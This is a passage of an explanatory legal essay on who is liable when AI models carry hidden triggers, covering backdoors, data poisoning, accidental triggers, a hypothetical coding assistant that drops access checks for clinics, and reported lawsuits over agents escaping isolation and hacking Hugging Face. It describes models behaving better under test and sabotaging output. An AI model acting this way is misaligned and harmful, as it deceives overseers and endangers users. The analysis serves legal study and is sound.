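# Legal liability for hidden conditional behaviour in AI models: those who plant it and those who miss it

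## How a model comes to behave harmfully only under certain conditions, and who might be sued

An artificial intelligence model can pass every ordinary test and still do harm when a particular word, date, topic, user or situation appears. The trigger is whatever sets off the harm, and conditional harmful behaviour is the wider pattern, whatever its cause. When a person or company puts such behaviour into a model on purpose, engineers call it a backdoor, and whoever put it there is the planter. A model can also pick up the behaviour without anyone intending it, and a company can easily sell or use a model that behaves this way without having helped create the problem.

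People harmed by a model's hidden behaviour would most obviously sue whoever planted it, but planters hide, and some live abroad or own nothing worth suing for. They therefore look to the companies that built, altered, sold and used the model, and ask whether one of them should have noticed the behaviour. Courts have few precedents for such claims. The first US suits over general-purpose models, listed in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are mostly complaints about chatbots and vulnerable users, so lawyers have to argue about hidden triggers from older rules.

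### Models, weights and triggers

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or program code. Programmers write the instructions of a traditional program, so a reader can in principle find the line that causes the harm. A modern model, as Ramakrishnan explains, consists of a vast array of numbers called weights. Developers start the weights at more or less random values, feed in the opening words of a sentence, compare the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. They repeat this until the predictions are reliable. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can tell what they do simply by reading them.

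Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model to answer legal questions, or to stop it giving advice on weapons. The company that first trained the model, the original developer, can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights. Anyone may download, run and alter a model with published weights, which is called an open-weight model. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product is a downstream developer. Publication is hard to undo, and the original developer can no longer watch how the copies behave or correct flaws in them.

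*Gaperon*, a family of French and English models, offers a harmless example of a trigger. Its developers planted sequences of words that make the models switch language, and disclosed this. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the report published with the models, the smallest model switched about 90 per cent of the time and the largest about 99 per cent, although the trigger text made up only between one in two million and one in four million of the word fragments in the training data. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) ranked these models' attention heads, small components that carry information between words, by how much each contributed to the trigger and to the ordinary choice of language. The two top-ten lists had roughly three to six heads in common. The overlap is only partial, and a trigger that weakens program code may work differently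 from one that switches language. Still, the result suggests that an inspector should not expect to find a separate block of "backdoor code" to delete.

Ordinary testing can miss conditional behaviour because a test reveals it only if the tester happens to include the condition. If one everyday prompt in ten thousand names a health-care client, a tester who tries a thousand such prompts at random has about a 90 per cent chance of never including one. Someone who plants the behaviour deliberately can make the condition even less likely to appear in a test. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to government AI systems, describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase together with the name of a specific company that nobody would type during a laboratory test. Methods other than guessing the trigger can also fail. In *Uncovering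 Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), ten different attempts to coax the behaviour out could not separate models that had it from models that did not.

It also matters who supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes attacks in which the attacker types a secret phrase from attacks in which an innocent user triggers the behaviour with common words. In the second kind, no wrongdoer is using the model when the harm begins, and the user has no reason to suspect anything.

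### Four origins

A model can come to behave harmfully only under certain conditions because the original developer planted the behaviour as company policy, a rogue employee planted it, an outsider poisoned the training data, or training produced it by accident. The resulting models may look identical from outside, but the law will often treat these cases very differently, because intention matters a great deal in criminal law and to some extent in most other areas of law.

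Volkswagen is the best-known precedent for hidden conditional behaviour adopted as company policy. Software in its diesel cars recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and changed the engine's settings to pass it, while on the road the cars polluted far more. A West Virginia University team found the gap by measuring emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015. Emissions law already called such a component a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI and defines it by three elements: something that detects the test, a concealed change of behaviour, and a gap between tested and real performance that makes the product look better than it is. The concealment element excludes a model that openly refuses certain requests, even though that model also behaves conditionally.

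The clearest corporate AI example in Ferrara's paper is much milder than the Volkswagen case. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version to the public. Meta switched between two models rather than hiding a trigger in one. Researchers have also reported models that write weaker code for some users than for others, though such a difference does not by itself show who or what caused it.

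A rogue employee needs access more than authority. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, who can also study the company's filters and write examples that evade them. They worry about junior engineers, who handle the data and weights directly, and about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Executives are harder to classify, because if a chief executive secretly ordered a backdoor, a court would have to decide whether the company itself did it or was the victim of someone who abused a position of trust.

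Outsiders can teach a model a behaviour its developer did not choose by slipping material into its training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers collect much of that data from the public internet, where anyone can post material. Banerjee and Aarne treat one case as proof that this already happens. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way for users to get round its safety rules. Vassilev, in slides for the US standards agency NIST, says an attacker needs to poison only about 0.001 per cent of the data. But the attacker cannot be sure that the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect, so Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Replacing the model's genuine weights with a doctored copy is more reliable. With either method, the original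 developer is a victim but can still be sued.

In the by-product cases, nobody plants the harmful behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were harmful, and they were not about recipes. In a second experiment, closer to commercial practice, the team mixed insecure program code with ordinary helpful conversation. When code made up a fifth of the mix, less than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were harmful, but this rose to 22.3 per cent when it was asked to format its reply as Python code. Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour hid the problem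 from the standard tests without removing it.

These were small, artificial experiments with bad data that the researchers had deliberately included. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found accidental triggers in commercial models, though with far less alarming results. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Another Claude model refused a routine programming request, apparently because the request contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". For a model whose training data is public, the team could often trace such failures to a pattern in the data that its developers had overlooked. Together, the two papers make it plausible that an accidental trigger could have serious consequences, but neither documents such a case in a commercial product.

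### The coding assistant and the clinic

An invented case shows how the legal questions arise. A large AI company, the original developer, trains a coding model and publishes its weights. A smaller firm, the downstream developer, downloads the model, fine-tunes it and sells it as a coding assistant. A software contractor buys the assistant and uses it to build an online records system for a clinic. The contractor is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished product to use.

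One of the contractor's programmers types a request that names the clinic. The assistant writes an access check for other clients, a few lines of code that confirm a person is allowed to see the record they ask for, but it leaves the check out when a prompt names a health-care client. The records system works, the programmer's tests pass, and the clinic starts using it. Months later, thieves discover that the system lets them read or change any patient's file. They copy the records to sell and alter one of them. A nurse relies on the altered record and gives the patient the wrong dose of a medicine, which causes lasting injury.

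The missing lines cost the clinic money, because it has to pay investigators, write to its patients and rebuild the system. They also lead to the patient's bodily injury. US courts are much more willing to compensate the patient, because the economic loss rule, with some exceptions, leaves financial loss without injury or property damage to contract law. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The clinic could easily lose more money than the patient and still have a weaker claim against the AI companies.

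The story does not say how the behaviour got into the model, and any of the four origins would fit. Managers at the original developer may have ordered it, or an employee may have added it. A stranger may have put bad medical software in public code repositories. Or the downstream developer may have caused the problem unknowingly, by fine-tuning the model on insecure code that happened to come mostly from health-care projects.

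The thieves are the most to blame and probably the hardest to find. The patient will first consider suing the clinic, then the contractor and the two developers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility can be divided among a model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised it and the user, and that open models make the division harder. The original developer might object that it gave its model away for free. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that ordinary tort principles don't grant immunity for this, and that the belief that they do rests on a discredited theory that once protected charities.

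### Crime, tort and contract

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes, usually only if the accused acted with a guilty state of mind. The thieves have clearly committed a crime, and someone who deliberately planted a backdoor may have too. A company that failed to find a backdoor generally has not.

Contract law enforces promises, and generally only the people who made an agreement can sue on it. The clinic has a contract with the contractor, the contractor has one with the downstream developer, and the downstream developer uses the model under a licence from the original developer. The patient has no agreement with either AI company.

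A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, normally for money. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them. The patient can therefore sue companies they have never heard of.

In a standard negligence claim the patient would have to prove four things:

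- Duty: the defendant owed the patient an obligation to take care. For physical injury this is often the easiest step.
- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, the caution the law expects of a reasonable firm in its position. Against the downstream developer, the argument would be about what testing it should have done before selling the assistant.
- Causation: the breach led to the injury. The defendants will say that better testing would have missed the trigger anyway, or that the thieves' crime was the real cause.
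- Damage: the patient suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates. The wrong dose qualifies.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In product liability law, the claimant generally has to show instead that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

### Five views, often held together

Lawyers disagree about which of these tools the law should mainly rely on. Some treat planting hidden behaviour as computer sabotage or fraud. Others would have the companies divide the risk among themselves by contract, or would make liability depend on reasonable care. There is also a case for holding the maker liable without proof of fault, and another for having regulators write the standard in advance.

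Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, and considers it the only tort liability that clearly applies to US AI developers today, but still concludes that advance regulation is urgently needed. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort if they had to pick, but they want tort to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to back it up afterwards. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose several liability rules side by side, but leave open whether tort law can manage such a mixture. In the clinic's case, a prosecutor could charge the thieves while the clinic sued the contractor for breach of contract and the patient sued both developers in tort.

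## The view that planting hidden behaviour is computer sabotage or fraud

Someone who hides a harmful behaviour in a model and leaves it for a stranger to set off looks much more like a saboteur than a careless manufacturer. Lawyers who hold this view want the law to focus on whoever planted the behaviour and to punish their intention.

There are good arguments for this view. In the clinic example, the planter is the only person, apart from the thieves, who wanted something bad to happen. Police can search homes, seize laptops and ask foreign governments for help, none of which an injured patient can do, and planters are hard to find without such powers. Prosecutors can also charge an attempt, so they don't have to wait until someone is hurt. And because the rule requires intent, a firm that gives away its model's weights in good faith does not have to fear prosecution if a stranger poisoned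 its training data.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide written for Congress, traces the Act to the early 1980s and, by many accounts, to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls the US nuclear arsenal. Most of the Act still deals with people who access computers without permission. Someone who plants hidden behaviour in a model does not break into the victims' computers, because the victims download and install the model themselves.

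### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Under the Act, it is an offence to knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause unauthorized damage to a protected computer (18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A)). The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused broke into the computer.

The term "protected computer" covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including one outside the United States if its use affects US commerce. The clinic's online records system plainly qualifies.

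"Transmission" is less clear when a planter simply publishes weights on a website. A defence lawyer could argue that the victim, a downstream developer, caused the transmission by downloading them. Toshiba and a US subsidiary of NEC made a related argument in a 1999 class action over floppy-disk controllers, the chips that manage reading and writing to a disk. The buyers alleged that faulty microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, could write data to the wrong place when the computer was busy and then report no error. The companies replied that "transmission" meant one computer sending code to another. Judge Heartfield (1999) disagreed in *Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc.*, and held that it included designing, making and selling a product containing the faulty code.

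A federal appeals court also read "transmission" broadly in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), where an employee had loaded an erasure program onto a company laptop. The court did not think it mattered whether the program came by download or by disk. On this reading, publishing weights is very probably a transmission. The weights are surely "information", even if a judge doubted that an array of numbers is a "program" or "code". If the coding assistant runs on the downstream developer's own servers, the contractor never receives the weights but still receives the insecure code that the assistant writes.

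"Damage" is harder to establish. The Act defines it as anything that impairs the "integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or other information. The thieves' alteration of the patient's record clearly qualifies, but their copying of the other records may not, because the definition leaves out confidentiality. In *Shurgard v. Safeguard* (2000), a federal court in Washington State read "integrity" broadly enough to cover copied trade secrets, but many later judges have declined to follow it.

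The missing access check may not itself count as damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system. The clinic's records system was never sound, because the assistant helped to build it with the weakness, and a defence lawyer will argue that nobody can impair a system that did not yet exist. A prosecutor could answer that the system would have been sound without the planter, but it is safer to rely on the altered record as the damage and treat the missing check as the means of causing it.

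That involves other people: a programmer who accepted the code, a contractor who delivered it and thieves who exploited it. Heartfield applied the general rule of criminal law that someone with the necessary intent can be guilty even if innocent intermediaries carry out the act. The thieves are not innocent, but on Heartfield's account another person's crime breaks the chain of causation only when the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated it. Someone who removes access checks from health-care software can reasonably anticipate that thieves will exploit it.

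### Has a user who downloads a model agreed to the damage?

The planter could claim that the downstream developer gave authorization by choosing the model, accepting its licence and running it. Two early cases about "time bombs", code that disables a program on a set date, suggest that this claim should fail.

In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a medical imaging company in Dallas was in a dispute with its software supplier over money. The supplier mailed it a routine update disk, which the company installed without knowing that it would shut the system down on 31 January 1996. The company found out in time, obtained an extension and sued. The court ruled that sending disabling code on a disk could fall within the Act if the sender intended harm. As Heartfield explains, the court reasoned that a 1994 amendment had moved the Act's focus from unauthorized access to the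 defendant's intent.

*Gomar v. Novelli* (1998) concerned a laminating machine. Its maker, also in a dispute over payment, allegedly installed a time bomb before delivery, and the machine began to fail when nobody reset the date. The court found no general exemption for disabling code used in business, and stressed that this code was undisclosed. Both customers had agreed to receive the software, yet neither had agreed to the part that would hurt them. A planted trigger is at least as well hidden, and its planter usually does not even have an unpaid bill to point to. (Suppliers have since learned to write contract terms that purport to authorize disabling code.)

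Later cases are less favourable to victims. In 2010 a federal court in California considered an Apple update that disabled iPhones their owners had unlocked. It held that installing the update voluntarily counted against the owners' claim that Apple had acted without authorization. In *Parziale v. HP*, filed in 2019, a printer owner complained that HP had sent an update over the internet that made the printer reject competitors' ink cartridges. An owner who never chose to install an update has a better argument than one who clicked "accept". On that reasoning, the clinic's contractor is in a weaker position than the printer owner because it picked its coding assistant from a catalogue, even though its supplier told it far less than HP told the printer owner.

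The time-bomb cases seem to be the better guide. Apple had warned its customers that the update might disable unlocked phones, and a person who goes ahead after a warning has accepted some of the risk, but no one warned the contractor. This is also why the developers of *Gaperon* face little legal risk. Their language-switching triggers do no harm, and anyone who downloads the models can read about them.

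### Applying the offence to the four origins

The remaining element is that the planter must intend the damage as well as the transmission. In *Pulte Homes* the court looked for a conscious purpose of causing damage. Whether this element is met therefore depends on how the behaviour got into the model, even where two models behave identically.

Suppose first that the original developer's managers ordered the backdoor. If they wanted to expose health-care records, they have committed the offence, and the company probably has too. But a company might secretly make its free model write worse code for certain industries because it hopes to sell them a better one. It then intends the code to be worse, but may not intend to impair any computer. A jury might infer intent to impair from the intent to supply worse code, or it might decide that the company acted unscrupulously but did not commit the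 offence.

A rogue employee is the easiest to convict, and a recent prosecution comes close to the clinic's facts. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, lost some responsibilities in a 2018 reorganisation and began planting malicious code in the company's systems. One piece checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company directory. Its name, "IsDLEnabledinAD", was evidently short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". When the company disabled the account in September 2019, the code locked out thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him in August 2025 to four years in prison.

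Lu's code stayed harmless until its trigger condition was met, and it would have passed any test run while Lu still worked at the company. But it was ordinary code that investigators could read, and it pointed to Lu as its author. They would find nothing as easy to read in a backdoor spread through a model's weights.

Lu's employer was the victim, but when an AI company's employee plants a backdoor that hurts outsiders, they will argue that the company is liable. US law makes an employer criminally liable for the acts of an employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit, a rule that goes back to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The civil rule is broadly similar. The company should therefore escape both kinds of liability if an engineer plants a trigger purely for his own gain, such as to sell access to thieves,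 but it may well be liable if he does it to win the company a contract, even if the managers knew nothing.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2020, after an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. It held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta over a disciplinary matter. The rule is fair to the employer but hard on the victims, who are left with a claim against an individual in prison. They can still argue that the employer itself was careless in supervising its staff, but that is a negligence claim and doesn't depend on sabotage.

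When an outsider poisons training data, the original developer's model is itself the damaged "program", and the developer is a victim as well as a possible defendant. But the outsider only put text on a public website, and the developer's own software collected it. Artists already do something similar with Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago that makes changes to images that people barely notice but that cause a model trained on them to learn the wrong things. These artists intend to impair models to deter companies from taking their work without permission, and it is not obvious that they should be criminals. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), by Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, applied computer-crime, copyright and tort law to several kinds of attack on models, including poisoning, and concluded that some are more likely to lead to liability than others. The paper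 also urged engineers to build systems with later forensic investigation in mind, which would help a prosecutor who has to prove intent.

If the behaviour was a by-product of training, there is no offence. The company that fine-tuned its assistant on insecure health-care code caused the same injury as a saboteur would have, but unintentionally.

If the planter acted intentionally, the penalty depends on the consequences. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if it causes any of several listed harms, including at least $5,000 of loss within a year, interference with medical care, and physical injury. The maximum is twenty years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and life for a death. The planter in the clinic's case could therefore face a much longer sentence than Lu received.

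### Suing under the same statute

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA also lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" because of a violation sue for compensation or an injunction. The claimant has to show one of five aggravating factors, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The other factors include physical injury and interference with medical care. A claimant who can show only the financial factor can recover only economic damages.

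The clinic fits this scheme well. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and the clinic's bill for investigators alone would probably exceed $5,000. This route is valuable to the clinic because the economic loss rule makes it hard to recover the same money in negligence. The patient's position is less clear. Physical injury is one of the listed factors, but the US Supreme Court observed in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A defendant could argue that the injury allows a civil claim but is not itself something the Act compensates.

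A claim must also be brought within two years of the act complained of or of the discovery of the damage. The second date is essential for hidden behaviour, which may lie dormant for much longer than two years.

All this helps only against a violator, and a company that missed the behaviour has not violated section 1030(a)(5)(A). For a short time *Shaw* made that less certain. The buyers argued that every new sale of a laptop was another knowing transmission of defective code. Heartfield refused to throw out the claim. He also kept NEC's subsidiary in the case, although it had never sold Toshiba a controller. NEC had discovered the flaw in 1986, told its customers in 1987 and produced a corrected version. It had also accused Toshiba of copying its design, a dispute they settled with a royalty agreement. Heartfield thought NEC's subsidiary could have foreseen that copies would carry the faulty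 code into the market.

This should alarm an original developer that releases open weights, because strangers constantly copy and alter its model, and it can foresee that the copies will carry any flaw. But Heartfield only declined to rule for the defendants before trial, and never found that either company had intended damage. Toshiba settled in 1999 for about $2.1 billion, so no jury considered whether it had.

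In October 2001, Congress used the USA PATRIOT Act to add a sentence to section 1030(g) that bars civil actions under that section for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Lawyers widely read the change as a response to *Shaw*. It gives a downstream developer that failed to find a trigger an almost complete defence to a CFAA claim. It does not affect claims under state tort law, where most arguments about missed backdoors have to be made.

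It leaves open the case of a downstream developer that discovers the trigger, calculates what a recall would cost and goes on selling the assistant. This is no longer negligent design, so the bar on negligent-design claims does not obviously apply. But the company is trying to keep its sales, not to harm anyone's computer. If "intentionally" requires a conscious purpose, as in *Pulte Homes*, the company may escape liability under the CFAA even though it knew of the danger.

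### Recklessness in British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to covering that company. Section 3 applies to a person who does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorized, and either intends to impair the computer, its programs or its data or is reckless about doing so. Recklessness in English criminal law means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage, and the maximum rises to life imprisonment where the damage is to human life or health.

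A company that knows about a trigger and keeps selling is much better described as reckless than as acting intentionally. Recklessness might also describe an engineer who plants a trigger as a joke without thinking hard about who will set it off. In the United States, recklessness about damage is enough only if the person also intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which a seller of software usually hasn't done.

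Recklessness about the consequences is enough for the British offence, but the accused must know that the act is unauthorized. A company that honestly believes its customers agreed to run the model, faults included, lacks that knowledge. *DPP v Lennon* (2006) helps the prosecution a little. A teenager had sent a former employer some five million emails to overwhelm its server, and argued that anyone with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent does not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, consent to run a model does not extend to sabotage, and a seller who knows about the trigger would find it hard to claim otherwise.

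German law also requires less than purpose for computer sabotage under section 303b of the Criminal Code. It is enough that the offender foresaw the result as possible and accepted it. Neither country punishes a company under these provisions merely for failing to look for hidden behaviour.

### Volkswagen, Bosch and the law of fraud

Hacking law is a poor fit for some hidden behaviour that is obviously dishonest. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's emissions software recognised a test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. The software did not impair customers' cars in any ordinary sense, since the engines ran as the company had designed them to. The victims were the regulators and buyers whom Volkswagen had misled.

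Fraud law is well suited to planted hidden behaviour. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States over software that cheated emissions tests. The charges were conspiracy (including conspiracy to commit wire fraud), obstruction of justice, and importing goods by means of false statements. The company paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and two of its employees were sentenced to prison that year. Berris notes that wire fraud, unlike the CFAA's fraud offence, does not require unauthorized access. Prosecutors must show that someone took part in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property and used interstate communications to do it.

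A developer could face the same charge over a model that recognises a safety test and behaves better during it, if the developer arranged this to sell the model. Ferrara's definition of an AI defeat device includes a concealed change that makes the product look better than it is, which is close to a description of fraud. The charge is harder to apply to open-weight models, because someone who plants hidden behaviour in a model and gives it away takes no money from the people who download it. Prosecutors would have to find some other property that the scheme was meant to obtain.

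Consumer law requires less proof than fraud does, because under the FTC Act the US Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. The FTC, which sued Volkswagen in 2016 over its "clean diesel" advertisements, has to show only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A company that planted nothing could therefore be liable. If the downstream developer advertised its coding assistant as "screened for backdoors" but had never screened it, the advertisement would be deceptive whether or not the model contained one. A developer that made no such promise would be much safer, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to keep quiet about security.

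Germany's Federal Court of Justice used a third route, section 826 of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for intentionally harming another in a way that offends good morals. In May 2020 the court held Volkswagen liable under it to a man who had bought a used car from a dealer. He had no contract with Volkswagen, and his only loss was that he had bought a car he would not otherwise have wanted. Volkswagen had to take the car back and refund the price, minus an amount for his use of it. A US court applying the economic loss rule might well have limited him to a claim against the dealer. By analogy, a German clinic could recover its financial losses from a developer that deliberately planted a backdoor, if it could prove that the people in charge of the developer were responsible.

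Bosch's role in the affair is closer to that of a company that supplies a model to others. It made the engine control units and software that Volkswagen used, and it also supplied other manufacturers. In 2017 it agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle claims by US car owners, without admitting liability. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it 90 million euros for a negligent failure of supervision. Of that, 2 million was the penalty and the rest took away its profits. The prosecutors did not accuse the company of planning the fraud.

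So even here, where the hidden behaviour was deliberate and well documented, the authorities relied on carelessness when they dealt with the supplier, Bosch. The comparison favours AI developers in one respect. Bosch's engineers built functions into the control software that the car makers could use to cheat, whereas the original developer of a coding model usually supplies a general tool and may not know what a customer's fine-tuning will do to it.

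### Knowledge and wilful blindness: the OpenAI cases

A company seldom writes down that it intends to cause harm, so claimants try to show that it knew enough or deliberately avoided finding out. A group of lawsuits in California is now testing this approach, although they concern AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) rather than planted triggers.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the complaint puts the number of agents at roughly 700 and alleges that they stole credentials and uploaded malicious files. LASST relies on California's computer-crime statute,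 section 502 of the Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's evidence includes OpenAI's decision to switch off the agents' cyber safeguards and give them tasks that they could not solve in the intended way.

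The US Supreme Court set out a demanding test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. In the clinic's case, a downstream developer that never thought about triggers would not meet this test. A developer would very likely meet it if an engineer reported that the assistant kept dropping access checks for hospitals and managers then cancelled the investigation so that nothing would be on file.

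Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST as also relying on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, an argument that could matter more widely. Under that section, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers original developers, downstream developers and deployers. But the section only removes a defence, so a claimant who relies on a statute that requires knowledge must still prove that a human being, or the company, had it.

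OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, and as of early December 2026 the court appeared not to have ruled on its substance. LASST also has to show that it has standing to sue, because it was not the company that the agents hacked. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants sue over a business's unlawful practices if they have lost money or property. LASST claims as its loss the work and resources it diverted to the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in principle in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

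On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The difference matters legally because ignoring the signs implies knowledge, while missing them may only have been careless. By pleading unfair competition and nuisance, the state may be able to win without proving which OpenAI did. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

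Earlier in November, four advocacy groups turned that reply into a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems do not consistently behave as intended and know of no reliable way to control them. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' own warnings about AI.

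Courts will probably require more than general knowledge that models can hide harmful behaviour before convicting a developer of a computer crime. They might require knowledge of the specific trigger, or at least of a strong sign that the model had one. If general knowledge were enough, every developer that had read the research on backdoors could be guilty, and the most candid companies would be the easiest to convict. General knowledge fits much better into a negligence claim, where the question is what a reasonable company would have done about it.

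## The view that the parties should settle the risk by contract

A licence and two contracts already link the clinic, the contractor and the two developers. Lawyers who favour contract want courts to enforce whatever those documents provide about hidden faults. If the contractor wanted a guarantee against triggers, it could have asked for one and paid for it.

### The case for leaving it to agreement

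A contractor knows whether it is building a clinic's records system or a pub quiz, but the original developer, whose model thousands of strangers download, usually doesn't. The contractor is therefore better placed to decide how much protection the job needs. It can choose a supplier that offers a warranty on its model, hire a tester, buy insurance, or use the cheapest model and accept the risk. A single rule for everyone would make a contractor building a quiz pay for the level of protection a clinic needs.

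Free models depend even more on this freedom. Someone who gives a model away earns nothing from it that could pay for claims. If developers had to insure every bank and hospital that might use their free models, most would keep the models to themselves, and universities and volunteers would probably stop releasing them first. Section 9 of the Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for open-weight models, lets anyone who passes the software on charge for a warranty, as long as they give it only on their own behalf. A company can then sell a guaranteed version of a free model without involving its developers.

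Some suppliers do sell protection. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, gives customers of one of its services a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, and has insured itself against claims under the warranty. AI companies have also taken on a new risk when enough customers asked. In 2023 several of them, including Microsoft and Google, began promising to protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output.

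The risk of a hidden trigger is harder to price than the risk of a copyright claim, because an honest seller and an honest buyer are both guessing how likely a trigger is. Only someone who planted one would know. A trigger can also harm every customer who uses the model at once, and insurers handle that much less well than many small, separate risks.

### Warranties and disclaimers

A warranty is a promise about the thing sold. If the thing is not as promised, the warranty is broken however careful the seller was, so a buyer with a good warranty does not need to find out whether a trigger came from a saboteur, poisoned data or bad luck. Every US state except Louisiana has adopted, with some variations, the rules for sales of goods in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute.

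An express warranty (section 2-313) arises when the seller states a fact about the goods, makes a promise about them, describes them or shows a sample, and this becomes part of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty". For example, "adds an access check to every patient record" creates a warranty. Praise alone is not enough, so "the safest coding assistant on the market" probably doesn't create one.

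Small differences in wording can determine whether a developer has breached the contract. If a developer promises that it has screened its model for backdoors, it keeps that promise by screening, even if it misses the trigger. A developer that promises the model contains no backdoors breaches the contract if there is one, though it could argue that a backdoor is something a person plants on purpose, so the promise does not cover a trigger that training produced by accident.

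Other warranties apply even if nobody mentions them. Under section 2-314, a merchant who deals in goods of a certain kind promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. Under section 2-315, a seller who has reason to know that the buyer has a particular purpose for the goods and is relying on the seller's judgement promises that they suit that purpose. A coding assistant that drops access checks for health-care clients is unfit for writing health-care software. The contractor would have a good claim if it had told the salesperson about the clinic.

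Section 2-316 lets the seller disclaim these implied promises. To disclaim the warranty of ordinary fitness, the seller must mention "merchantability" and make any written disclaimer conspicuous, so many of these clauses are in capital letters. The words "as is" normally work too. An express promise is harder to disclaim, because it prevails over a disclaimer that a court cannot reasonably reconcile with it. A buyer that examined the goods before the sale, or refused to, also loses the implied warranties for faults that an examination should have revealed. This rule is little help to the seller of a model with a well-hidden trigger.

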